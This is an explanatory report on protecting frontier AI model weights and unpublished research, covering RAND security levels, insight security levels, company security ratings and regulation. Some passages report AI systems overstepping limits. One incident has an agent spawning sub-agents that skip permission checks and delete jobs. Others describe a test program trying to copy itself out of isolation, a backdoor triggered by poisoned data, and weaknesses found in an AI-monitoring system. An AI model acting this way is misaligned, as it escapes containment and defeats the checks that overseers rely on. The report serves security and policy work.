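Since any one measure can fail, RAND asks for independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each should keep the weights safe even if all the others have failed. If each layer fails with probability p, and something that defeats all of them at once happens with probability c, the chance that n layers fail is:

P = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

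Suppose each layer has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the layers fail independently, two fail together 1 percent of the time, four fail together 0.01 percent of the time, and eight fail together once in 100 million times. But if there is also a 1 percent chance of a failure common to every layer, such as a corrupt head of security or a flaw in a chip they all use, two layers fail together about 2 percent of the time and eight about 1 percent of the time. Most of the benefit of extra layers therefore depends on whether they have different staff, suppliers and designs.

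Companies hire outside specialists to attack their systems and find weaknesses before an enemy does, a practice called red-teaming. SL2 requires an outside review. At SL3 a company hires an elite team, pays for a long effort, and gives the team the system's design, its code and an employee's login, so it can also test what a dishonest insider could do. At SL4 the team needs experience with foreign intelligence services. It starts inside the protected area and looks for any way to get data out, while a test program keeps trying to copy itself to the internet. If the program succeeds, the company knows its isolation has failed.

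A company can learn what to repair from a successful test attack, but an unsuccessful one is only weak evidence of security. A company would need about 600 independent attempts, all failing, to show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that an attempt has at most a 0.5 percent chance of success. No company could afford that many realistic simulations of a major intelligence operation, so confidence in SL4 or SL5 will rest largely on expert judgement of the design.

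### The 2026 draft standard

RAND's lists describe what a secure system should have but not when a company should order the parts. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that Thiergart co-leads, began working on this in March 2025. Its technical group has about 100 members from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. In their March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, but note that contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

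The draft contains 43 controls in ten families, including access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. It builds on a catalogue from the standards institute NIST that American government agencies already use, and adds what else SL5 requires. Some controls are much more detailed than others. Ten mostly refer companies to existing NIST guidance on supply chains, while those for AI chips set out specific new functions.

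The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It does not expect them to work under such restrictions all the time, but wants them prepared to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with a similar purpose. It would give the US government and American companies the option of protecting a model from the most capable states if that becomes strategically important.

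A six-month switch is possible only if the slow work is already done, so the draft covers only measures with long lead times. Chip designers have to include security functions before a design goes to the factory, and these functions take years to develop. A company that asks for them after the chips are on sale has to wait for a later generation. Shielding has to go into a building's walls, floor and power supply, preferably during construction. Vetting staff also takes time to arrange, because a company has to set up its own system before it can check anyone. Software rules and access lists, by contrast, can change within months.

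Some preparation for disconnecting from the internet costs little. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to a company's chief information security officer, suggests laying extra network cables before anyone needs them and recording, with employees' consent, which websites they use for work. The company would then know which outside services it had to replace before disconnecting.

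According to MATS, a research training programme, the task force is building mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies. This work should resolve some questions that the draft leaves open, including how much data an enclave may send out and whether suitable chips will arrive in time. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, though it lists as an open question whether such a certificate means much without a government inspection.

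### Can anyone reach SL5?

RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers. For SL5 it claims only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations", so even a system that fully met SL5 would fail to stop some of them. RAND also wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" because several of the measures did not yet exist. It had left out of SL5 any ideas that needed new research or might not work at all, so the remaining obstacles are mainly engineering, money and government cooperation. That makes SL5 a reasonable goal, but nobody has yet shown that a working AI company can operate at that level.

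The record of intelligence agencies is a reason for doubt. Despite guarded buildings, isolated networks and staff with security clearances, they have lost some of their most valuable secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's classified documents. Starting in 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, and attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which disabled computers around the world in 2017. The same year, WikiLeaks published CIA hacking tools. Vetting has also failed for long periods. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside American intelligence for well over a decade, and RAND also cites Robert Hanssen, the most damaging spy in the FBI's history.

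These cases do not all count equally against SL5. An internal CIA review estimated that the employee behind the WikiLeaks material had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It found that the network had no effective controls on removable drives and that staff shared administrator passwords. The agency learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it a year later. A working cap on outgoing data might well have prevented most of the loss, so the case casts more doubt on the assumption that people will keep applying the measures than on the measures themselves. SL5 requires people to apply them for years without exception. Under RAND's list, staff may not connect an outside device to an isolated network even to repair a critical failure, and a company losing money by the hour would be under great pressure to break that rule.

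A model's weights are in some ways easier to protect than an intelligence agency's secrets. Analysts have to read intelligence reports to use them, and can remember what they read. Nobody needs to read a trillion weights, so a company can let only machines access the file and give people only the model's outputs. But an agency can lock a document in a safe, while thousands of chips may need the weights at every moment.

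Supporters of SL5 mostly accept that it would not be perfect. When RAND published its study, Nevo said that security "is never perfect", even at well-resourced organisations. Thiergart argues that companies can at least make attacks much more expensive and buy time to find better solutions. She also thinks security could buy time if an advanced model tried to copy itself out of a data centre. No system could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, in her view, but strong containment could prevent an immediate escape. Much of the equipment that protects weights from theft would also help contain models, though the 2026 draft does not yet include measures designed specifically against misaligned ones.

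The argument that better security deters theft by raising its cost is reasonably sound. If security cuts an attacker's chance of success from 5 percent to 0.5 percent per attempt, the average number of attempts needed rises from 20 to 200. At $10 million per attempt, the expected cost of the theft rises from $200 million to $2 billion, which is more than most models would be worth to a thief. A state that valued a model enough might still pay, and it could succeed on the first attempt.

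Delaying a theft helps most when others will soon match the model. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind, a thief who needs 100 days to copy the weights at the cap loses much of the advantage they hoped to gain. The company also has more than three months to notice the theft. But even a late theft might matter a great deal if the model could speed up AI research.

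## Protecting unpublished research ideas

Unlike model weights, research ideas are useful only if people read them, discuss them and try them out. Copies of a training method therefore end up on laptops, in chat threads, in slides for executives and in people's memories.

Caps on outgoing data make large files slow to steal, but they are useless for protecting research ideas, which take up little space when written down. If a page of text takes up 3 kilobytes, a daily cap of 10 gigabytes still lets out more than three million pages. An employee can also explain an idea to someone over dinner, without using the company's network.

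### What a stolen idea is worth

Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs*, an essay calling for much stricter security at AI companies, argues that American investment in AI will count for nothing if China can steal either the weights or the "key algorithmic secrets". A thief can use stolen weights at once, but they become outdated within months. A stolen method is useful only to a thief who can build it into a model, but it can then improve several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of refining a model with human ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before its publication would not have had a working model, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards more useful.

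The benefit of stealing a training method depends on how much the thief spends on training. A method that cuts the compute needed to a third, as the Chinchilla rule did for a model like GPT-3, lets a developer get three dollars' worth of training from each dollar. A state that spends $1 billion a year on training would gain the equivalent of another $2 billion a year, until somebody published the method or found a better one. A criminal group with $100,000 would gain the equivalent of $200,000, which is far too little to train a frontier model. Training methods are therefore most attractive to states and companies that already build large models, while weights are worth stealing for many more people. Techniques for improving a finished model are an exception, because a small team can apply them cheaply to weights it has downloaded.

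Thefts of ideas are also harder to detect. Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at an AI company was not worried about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembled the company's work. The story is third-hand, but the reasoning is mistaken, because a spy agency may hide a stolen model, and a competitor that uses a stolen method looks just like one that discovered it independently.

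### Forty-four routes

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the first systematic plan for protecting unpublished research ideas. They extended RAND's 2024 study of model weights, using the same five classes of attacker. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would help. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually.

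The result is a list of 44 routes to an idea. Thirty-eight come from the earlier study, and six are new:

- **Former employees** take what they know to their next job, sometimes without realising that it is secret.
- **Elicitation** means drawing out information in a seemingly innocent conversation, for example by asking a researcher at a conference why an approach failed.
- **Surveillance from outside** uses telescopes, drones or directional microphones. One commercial microphone has a claimed range of 150 metres.
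- **Surveillance from inside** uses hidden devices. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device in it, which the Americans did not find until 1952.
- **Shoulder surfing** means reading someone's screen or papers in person. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers obtained sensitive information this way in 91 percent of attempts. The sponsor, 3M, sells privacy filters for screens.
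- **Poisoned training data** could make a company's own model copy secrets to a less secure place when it encounters a particular phrase or date. This is the most speculative of the six. Anthropic has shown that a model can hide a harmful behaviour until a trigger appears, and that standard safety training may not remove it, but that model wrote insecure code and did not steal anything.

Most of these routes matter much less for weights, because nobody can read a trillion numbers off a screen or repeat them in conversation. Several of the older routes also become more serious. An AI coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may suggest part of a secret method to an employee who has no permission to open the original. The company can prevent this by giving the assistant only the permissions of the person using it, unless the developer has also trained the assistant on the secret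 code.

The workshop participants consistently ranked human sources as the most serious threat. They worried about bribery and planted employees, and about staff who accidentally reveal information in casual conversations and talks. They thought even amateurs could exploit some routes, including former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

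These ratings are weaker evidence than the precise number of routes suggests. Three of the participants were specialists in human sources and only one was an AI researcher, although researchers know best how ideas travel between laboratories. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined into scores from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means that most experts considered an attack feasible, not that it is likely to succeed or happens often. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but they are not there, so outsiders cannot check how much the experts disagreed. The workshop also predates the large improvements in AI hacking of 2026. The ranking of human sources is still plausible, because a conversation is enough to pass on many ideas.

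### From ordinary hygiene to sealed rooms

Each of RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) includes the weight-protection measures from the security level (SL) with the same number and adds measures to protect ideas. A company can aim for different levels for its weights and its ideas. For example, it might protect its weights against leading states at SL4 but its ideas only against professional hackers at ISL2.

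**ISL1** adds little to basic computer security. The company keeps experimental models off the public internet, installs software that detects intrusions, and has staff sign confidentiality agreements that specifically cover research methods.

At **ISL2**, managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it. Staff encrypt their devices, learn how spies approach people, and are not allowed to send research secrets through personal email or text messages. The company promptly removes departing employees' access and protects anyone who reports security problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI companies may already do most of what the first two levels require.

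At **ISL3**, the company formalizes the habit of sharing less. It divides its research into compartments with code names, lists who may enter each one, and has those people sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. Software records what passes between compartments and looks for unusual behaviour by employees. Staff may not use their own devices or USB drives for research, and they lock away papers and notebooks when they leave their desks. Defence contractors already work under similar rules.

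**ISL4** is meant to stop most operations by leading states, and it also restricts employees' private lives. They must get approval to travel abroad, report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and submit papers and some social media posts for review. They may work remotely only from approved offices. Guards can search their bags when they leave secure areas, where personal phones and Wi-Fi are forbidden. The most sensitive conversations take place in soundproof rooms, and metal shielding blocks radio signals. The company gives different people slightly different versions of a secret document so it can trace leaks.

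At **ISL5**, people can discuss the most valuable ideas only inside isolated buildings that meet the US government's standard for highly sensitive intelligence. They need a government security clearance or an equivalent, which may exclude foreign citizens. They cannot work remotely, may be unable to travel to some countries or conferences, and might have to live on site. The company also buys equipment for different compartments from different suppliers, so that one compromised supplier does not expose every compartment.

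The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2. At the higher levels, some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether shielding and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. The experts mostly accepted that strict measures were necessary against states and very costly, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's ideas were valuable enough to justify the cost.

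### One recipe, five levels of secrecy

To show how compartments work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a fictional company with a recipe for training models using much less compute than its competitors need. The training team developed the recipe. Dr Chen, on the data team, has to decide what data to collect next and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data. Without any security rules, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. The security levels change both how she gets her answer and what a thief can learn through her:

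| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What a thief gets by breaking in through her |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She reads the full recipe in the company's internal files | The full recipe, which any other employee's account would also give |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary | The summary and her own team's work |
| ISL3 | An authorised researcher writes a summary without the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, but repeated requests to other compartments raise an alarm |
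| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying her copy | The same, even with control of all her team's servers, and the company can trace a leaked copy |
| ISL5 | Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it over on a disk | The same, and stealing the recipe takes a separate operation against people or buildings she does not know |

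From ISL3 on, the training team knows the techniques and settings, while Dr Chen knows only which mix of data suits them. A training run needs both, so the company can have software combine them when the run starts and then delete the combined version. But if the run fails, the engineers who investigate may have to see everything. Compartments also work much better for a recipe with many parts than for one simple trick, which can't be divided among people.

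Nobody appears to have measured how much these rules slow research. In the first case Dr Chen gets her answer in minutes. At ISL5 she might wait days, and she cannot ask a quick follow-up question or notice something in the recipe that its authors missed.

A rough calculation shows how much delay a company could accept. Suppose it is four months ahead of a rival, and a leak would wipe out the whole lead. If compartments slow its research by 10 percent for a year, it loses 1.2 months, so they are worthwhile only if they cut the chance of the leak by at least 30 percentage points. With a 25 percent slowdown, it loses three months and needs a cut of at least 75 points. If research slows by more than a third, the company loses more than its four-month lead, even if the compartments work perfectly. This calculation counts only the company's lead, and a government that fears what a thief could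 do with the method might accept a much longer delay.

The wartime atomic bomb project faced the same choice. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded him to let them discuss the whole problem inside the laboratory. Many of them later said this openness sped up the work, but it may also have helped Klaus Fuchs give the Soviet Union such a complete description of the bomb.

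Compartments seem most worthwhile for a few methods that save a lot of compute and would be hard for others to rediscover. Applying them to every small improvement would slow everyone down to protect ideas that competitors may find within weeks.

### When researchers change jobs

Employees who move to a competitor take their knowledge with them, even if they return every document. Knowing what did not work can save the new employer months of failed experiments. Suppose 10 percent of a company's researchers leave each year. If 50 people know a secret, at least one will almost certainly leave within a year. If only five know it, the chance falls to 41 percent. Compartmentalizing secrets therefore helps against ordinary turnover as well as spying.

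Legal protection is limited. A non-compete agreement forbids an employee to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has refused to enforce almost all such agreements since 1872, and many economists and lawyers credit this with helping Silicon Valley grow. British courts and some other American states enforce reasonable ones. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationwide, but a federal court struck down the rule before it took effect. Where non-competes are enforceable, even a six-month one could last longer than many training methods remain valuable.

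Companies in California can still sue former employees who use their trade secrets, but they need evidence. In 2017 Waymo, a self-driving car company with the same owner as Google, sued Uber over an engineer who had downloaded about 14,000 files before he left. The engineer later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. His downloads left records, but someone who takes only the memory of which experiments failed leaves no such evidence. The law also distinguishes a company's secrets from an employee's general skill, and in research the boundary is often unclear.

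When researchers move between American companies, they spread methods among them. This does not by itself give the methods to a foreign state, but it lets a spy steal them from whichever company protects them worst. If only one company adopts ISL4, it may therefore greatly restrict its researchers' freedom and still not keep a method from the state it is worried about. Stricter non-competes would slow this spread but also make it harder for researchers to leave an employer whose conduct they consider dangerous.

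### Secrecy and safety review

Compartmentalizing information can also hide dangers from the people responsible for finding them. During the Manhattan Project, workers at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee purified uranium without being told how it could become dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman, sent by Los Alamos to inspect the plant, later recalled that army officers knew how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. They did not know that far less could start a dangerous chain reaction when dissolved in water. The plant became safer only after Los Alamos insisted on teaching the plant's staff the physics.

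An AI company could make a similar mistake. Its safety reviewers may need details of a model's training to judge whether that training could have rewarded deception. If they receive only a summary from the training team, as Dr Chen does, they depend on the people whose work they are supposed to check. They can still test the finished model, but tests may miss behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. Assigning a different reviewer to each compartment helps only partly, because two methods may be dangerous only in combination.

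Secrecy can also hinder outside researchers. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, criticizes AI companies for keeping some of their safety research private and delaying other work with long embargoes. It accepts that some results are too dangerous to publish, but calls for better ways to distinguish these from results that companies withhold without good reason. The publication reviews at ISL4 could lengthen such delays unless safety findings have a faster route.

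A company could give a few safety reviewers access to every compartment and let them report directly to its board. That access would conflict with ISL5, which bars people in the most sensitive compartments from working in others. It would also make the reviewers the company's most valuable targets, because a spy who recruited one of them could learn what is in every compartment.

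## How well AI companies are protected now, and what is required of them

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the third of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights. A company at SL3 should be able to keep its weights from criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, but not from the intelligence services of leading states.

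### Where the ratings come from

The newspaper attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters account carried by Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

Two former officials criticised the companies under their own names. According to Gupta, Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied the companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies "could do a lot more" and that someone should require them to. Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments.

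Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published earlier in 2026, also put frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. RAND does not certify companies, so each of these ratings is a judgement of how closely a company matches a list of measures. Even the difference between meeting SL3 and falling just below it may matter, because a single gap can be enough for a thief.

### What Anthropic admits

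Anthropic has published more about its own weaknesses than the unnamed sources disclosed. It uses a scale of its own, on which its most capable models have "ASL-3" protection. Despite the similar name, this is not RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, explains that ASL-3 aims to protect weights against most attackers outside governments, such as criminals, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic explicitly excludes three groups:

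- state programmes that target Anthropic specifically
- about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing, which can develop new attacks from flaws nobody else knows about
- "sophisticated insiders"

The last exclusion is broad, because Anthropic counts as sophisticated any insider who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. So ASL-3 is not meant to stop a researcher who works with the weights every day, even if she knows little about espionage. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so Rosen's judgement that Anthropic is not fully at SL3 agrees with the company's own claims, at least on this point.

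Anthropic has defences that would hinder such a person. The report lists ten controls, several of which are also on RAND's lists. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights, and the network limits how fast data can leave sensitive areas. Employees' devices run only approved software. People with special privileges on the cloud systems have to log in again every hour. Sensitive systems block even valid logins from unapproved networks, so a thief should not be able to get in from their own machine with only a stolen password.

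The public version omits the details that would show how well these controls work. For example, it doesn't give the cap on outgoing data, so outsiders can't calculate how long a thief would need to copy the weights. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the next edition has the same number of controls and adds caveats to six of them, but Anthropic blacked out the caveats and didn't say which six controls they apply to. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold this information, since a list of known weaknesses would help a thief, but the public therefore has to take the strength of the controls on trust.

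In the August report Anthropic again left sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers out of scope, and added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. It expects the problem to get harder for three reasons. New data centres belong to providers whose security varies, and models may improve attackers' skills faster than companies improve their defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as companies check customers more strictly and make distillation harder.

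One incident in that report shows how an insider, or a hijacked program, might escape notice. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log or monitor gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, though monitoring still does not cover every employee. Someone who copied files instead of deleting jobs would have left much less to notice.

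### Deadlines that may come too late

The main security goal in Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. The company could meet that goal without making the most difficult ones. In October 2026 it added physical security at data centres to the work, because it had begun building more of its own.

According to the same roadmap, AI systems could plausibly fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. This is the kind of model a state would most want to steal, and Anthropic may have it months before the July deadline. The company expects to have met most of its goals by then, but not all. Even fully meeting the July goal would not necessarily stop a leading state, because the goal does not promise SL4 or SL5.

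Isolated networks, which RAND requires at SL5, are further away. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted they were feasible within one to two years. It also moved the deadline for a trial of them from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary improvements first. This was defensible, because an isolated network takes years to improve security while a badly configured server is a danger today, but a company that always puts ordinary improvements first will never build an isolated network.

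Anthropic has since carried out the trial. It built prototype environments and ran real work in them to learn how much productivity it would lose, but it has not published how much the work slowed. The trial mostly left out physical security. Anthropic plans to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". It has also listed the controls it would need and begun to install them. The SL5 Task Force recommends this preparation.

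In October Anthropic declared that it had achieved the roadmap's goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" ahead of schedule. Its evidence came from tests of the filters that block help with biological weapons, in which an automated attacker matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. This is a good result for the filters, but the tests did not measure whether an intruder could reach the weights.

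### What companies commit to

Anthropic recommends more security for the industry than it promises to provide alone. According to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities names RAND's SL4 as the standard the whole industry should meet. The policy lists Anthropic's own plans separately, and Anthropic can change them. Zvi objects that if keeping the world safe takes SL4, a company that does less is by its own account not safe enough. Anthropic could answer that if it alone met SL4, a state could still steal a similar model from a competitor. This is a fair answer about the benefit to the world, but it doesn't make Anthropic's own weights any safer.

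Google DeepMind ties its commitments to RAND's security levels (SLs). It plans SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, according to a proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP). SL2 is not designed to stop a criminal syndicate. In the September 2025 edition of its framework, DeepMind recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that can fully automate it. It therefore recommends more protection for a model that could help a rival build better AI than for one that could help a terrorist. That is consistent if only a state could use the AI research model, but a terrorist group might well hire a criminal to steal the model that could help it cause mass casualties.

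IFP is harsher about OpenAI, saying the company committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does require security controls for such models and describes the general kinds. But OpenAI judges those controls by its own standard, and the framework does not include a RAND level, so outsiders cannot tell from it which attackers the company means to stop.

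### Why companies spend too little

Companies underspend on security because careful companies fall behind careless ones and outsiders bear much of the harm from poor security. IFP gives the example of a foreign government that plants a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in a future war. The flaw would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime.

A company may spend too little on security when a theft would also harm others. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and a security programme would cut the chance of theft from 20 to 10 percent. On average, the programme would save the developer $100 million and society as a whole $1 billion. If it costs $300 million, a developer that considers only its own accounts will turn it down, even though the benefit to society is more than three times the cost.

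Competition adds to the problem because the security measures needed against states could slow the development of new models, as Rosen told the Financial Times. If every company had to accept the same delay, their ranking would stay about the same and they would have little reason to object, except that a foreign competitor outside the rules might catch up. For this reason, Neuberger's view that somebody should require more security makes sense even if every chief executive already agrees with her.

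### What the law requires

American law requires the largest developers to describe their security but mostly lets them decide how strong it should be. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against tampering or transfer by insiders and outsiders. A company that promised only modest security would comply if it delivered what it promised. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

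SB 53 also requires a developer to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a spy agency copied a model, the theft would not by itself meet that definition.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law and also doesn't specify a required level of security. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

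The European Union requires somewhat more. Its AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the hardware they run on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including non-state outside groups and the company's own insiders. This is close to RAND's description of SL3, though the code doesn't name a security level. Signatories must also consider what other attackers to expect, which lets regulators ask about state attackers. They must report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt.

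The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, so the duty applies mainly to the few models near the frontier.

| Rule | Security level named | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None; the company describes its own practices | Attorney general, who can sue for false statements or broken promises |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
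| EU AI Act and code of practice | None; the company names the attackers it must stop | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents |

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has stronger powers than the American states, but it would still need people who can tell from a company's documents whether an intelligence service could breach the company's security.

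Companies write their own frameworks under all three sets of rules. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a free template based mostly on the European code. A company may also keep one document for regulators and another for its own ambitions, as Anthropic does with its "frontier compliance framework" and its scaling policy. According to Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin calls the compliance framework weaker and complains that it has no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. A state would gain most from stealing those models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin at length and disputed parts of his wider criticism.

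### Proposals for a federal rule

The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would make the two states' approach national law. On a first reading, Zvi found in *AI #179 Part 2* that it adds an emergency power to shut models down but does not require companies to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would enforce it. The states would permanently lose the right to enforce their own rules, and nobody else could step in if the under secretary chose not to act.

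*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that the law require a security programme that withstands both outsiders and insiders and grows stricter as the consequences of a theft become worse. Companies would regularly hire people to attack their systems, and would tell a government agency what kinds of weakness this exposed and whether they had repaired them. They would have to report the theft of weights even if it had not hurt anyone, which would close California's gap. The government could eventually run some of the tests, alone or with the company.

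Anthropic does not name a security level here, although its scaling policy recommends SL4. A fixed level would be easier to enforce and harder to dispute, but it could become outdated, and an agency might waste effort checking compliance with a list from 2024. A rule could avoid this by naming the class of attacker a company must stop and letting the company choose the methods. The European code already does something similar, but it also lets the company choose the most dangerous attacker it must stop.

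Inspections may matter more than the wording of a published framework, because they can find weaknesses that the framework cannot reveal. Early in 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since repaired. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so when it came out. By late October METR had questioned Anthropic's methods for assessing risk but agreed that the risk was low. METR's agreement does not certify that Anthropic is secure, since Anthropic itself says that it cannot stop an advanced state.

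### What only a government can supply

Even with money and inspections, a company would need help to reach SL5. An AI company does not know which foreign agencies are trying to steal from it or how, because that information is classified. Rosen says companies need access to classified threat assessments and to specialised government expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also asked for stronger channels for sharing information between companies and governments.

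IFP published the most detailed plan for this support, the national sprint towards SL5 that Nevo proposed. The White House would coordinate it over two to three years, with the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. The government has been reluctant to share its methods for making hardware resist tampering, and IFP wants it to license or release them to chip makers. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to report regularly on plots to steal or sabotage AI systems, and to speed up security clearances for the employees who need to read those reports.

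Companies also cannot vet people well alone. IFP proposes that the government develop a screening process for people with access to sensitive systems, with changes to employment law if necessary. It cites the American nuclear regulator as a precedent.

Under IFP's proposal, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months as a foreign intelligence service might, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and deception. They would also run tests starting from an employee's login, to see what a disloyal employee could do. No commercial firm can offer this, because the most valuable attack methods are secret. Some companies may be reluctant to let the NSA into systems holding their most valuable property, particularly after the government shut down two of Anthropic's models in June. An agency that finds a flaw in common software also has a reason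 to keep it for its own operations rather than help the company fix it. A workable scheme would therefore have to require agencies to disclose the flaws they find to the company. IFP does call for companies to fix critical findings quickly.

The buildings are the most expensive part. IFP thinks an SL5 data centre is unlikely without government support. It proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch, then full-scale sites. The government would own these, and companies would help operate them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. IFP estimates that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars but does not break the figure down. Frontier training runs cost roughly $1 billion each in 2025, so no company would spend tens of billions to protect one model, even if it could reuse the site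 for the next.

A company could also move a model to a pilot site in an emergency, if it discovered only after training that the model was dangerous. This would help only if nobody had stolen the weights before the move. The company would have to delete every other copy, stop serving the model from its ordinary data centres, and let its researchers work with it only inside the site.

If the sprint began in January 2027, it would end between early 2029 and early 2030 on IFP's timetable. That is at least two years after the date when Anthropic thinks AI could begin to automate the work of large research teams. But each measure would be useful on its own, and the government could start sharing intelligence and testing companies' defences long before construction began on a secure data centre.

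## Prevent, delay or adapt: the dispute over non-proliferation

IFP's proposed sprint to SL5 aims to keep the most capable states from stealing AI models. Some prominent supporters of non-proliferation think this is the wrong goal, including Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. Their 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls security that could withstand a superpower "implausible" and concentrates on terrorists instead. Their critics doubt that even terrorists can be kept from dangerous AI for long, and want governments to prepare for its spread.

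### Rogue actors and rival states

Hendrycks and his co-authors would deter rival states and restrict what "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, can obtain. A superpower can build advanced AI on its own, but it has a lot to lose. If it tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then perhaps by striking its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Terrorists are less predictable, so threats may not restrain them.

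The proposed restrictions start with chips. Sellers would need licences that name each buyer, and owners would have to report every resale. A chip could also estimate its location by timing signals from known places, and shut down if it was in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to reduce smuggling but not end it.

They would also protect model weights and research ideas against well-funded terrorists and against employees who believe AI should be free for everyone. They reject the stricter security needed against leading states because it would take years and drive away talent. At most American AI companies, they write, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals. They also consider theft by a superpower less dangerous than publication, since a thief that keeps its copy secret doesn't arm terrorists. They therefore want an international ban on releasing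 the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

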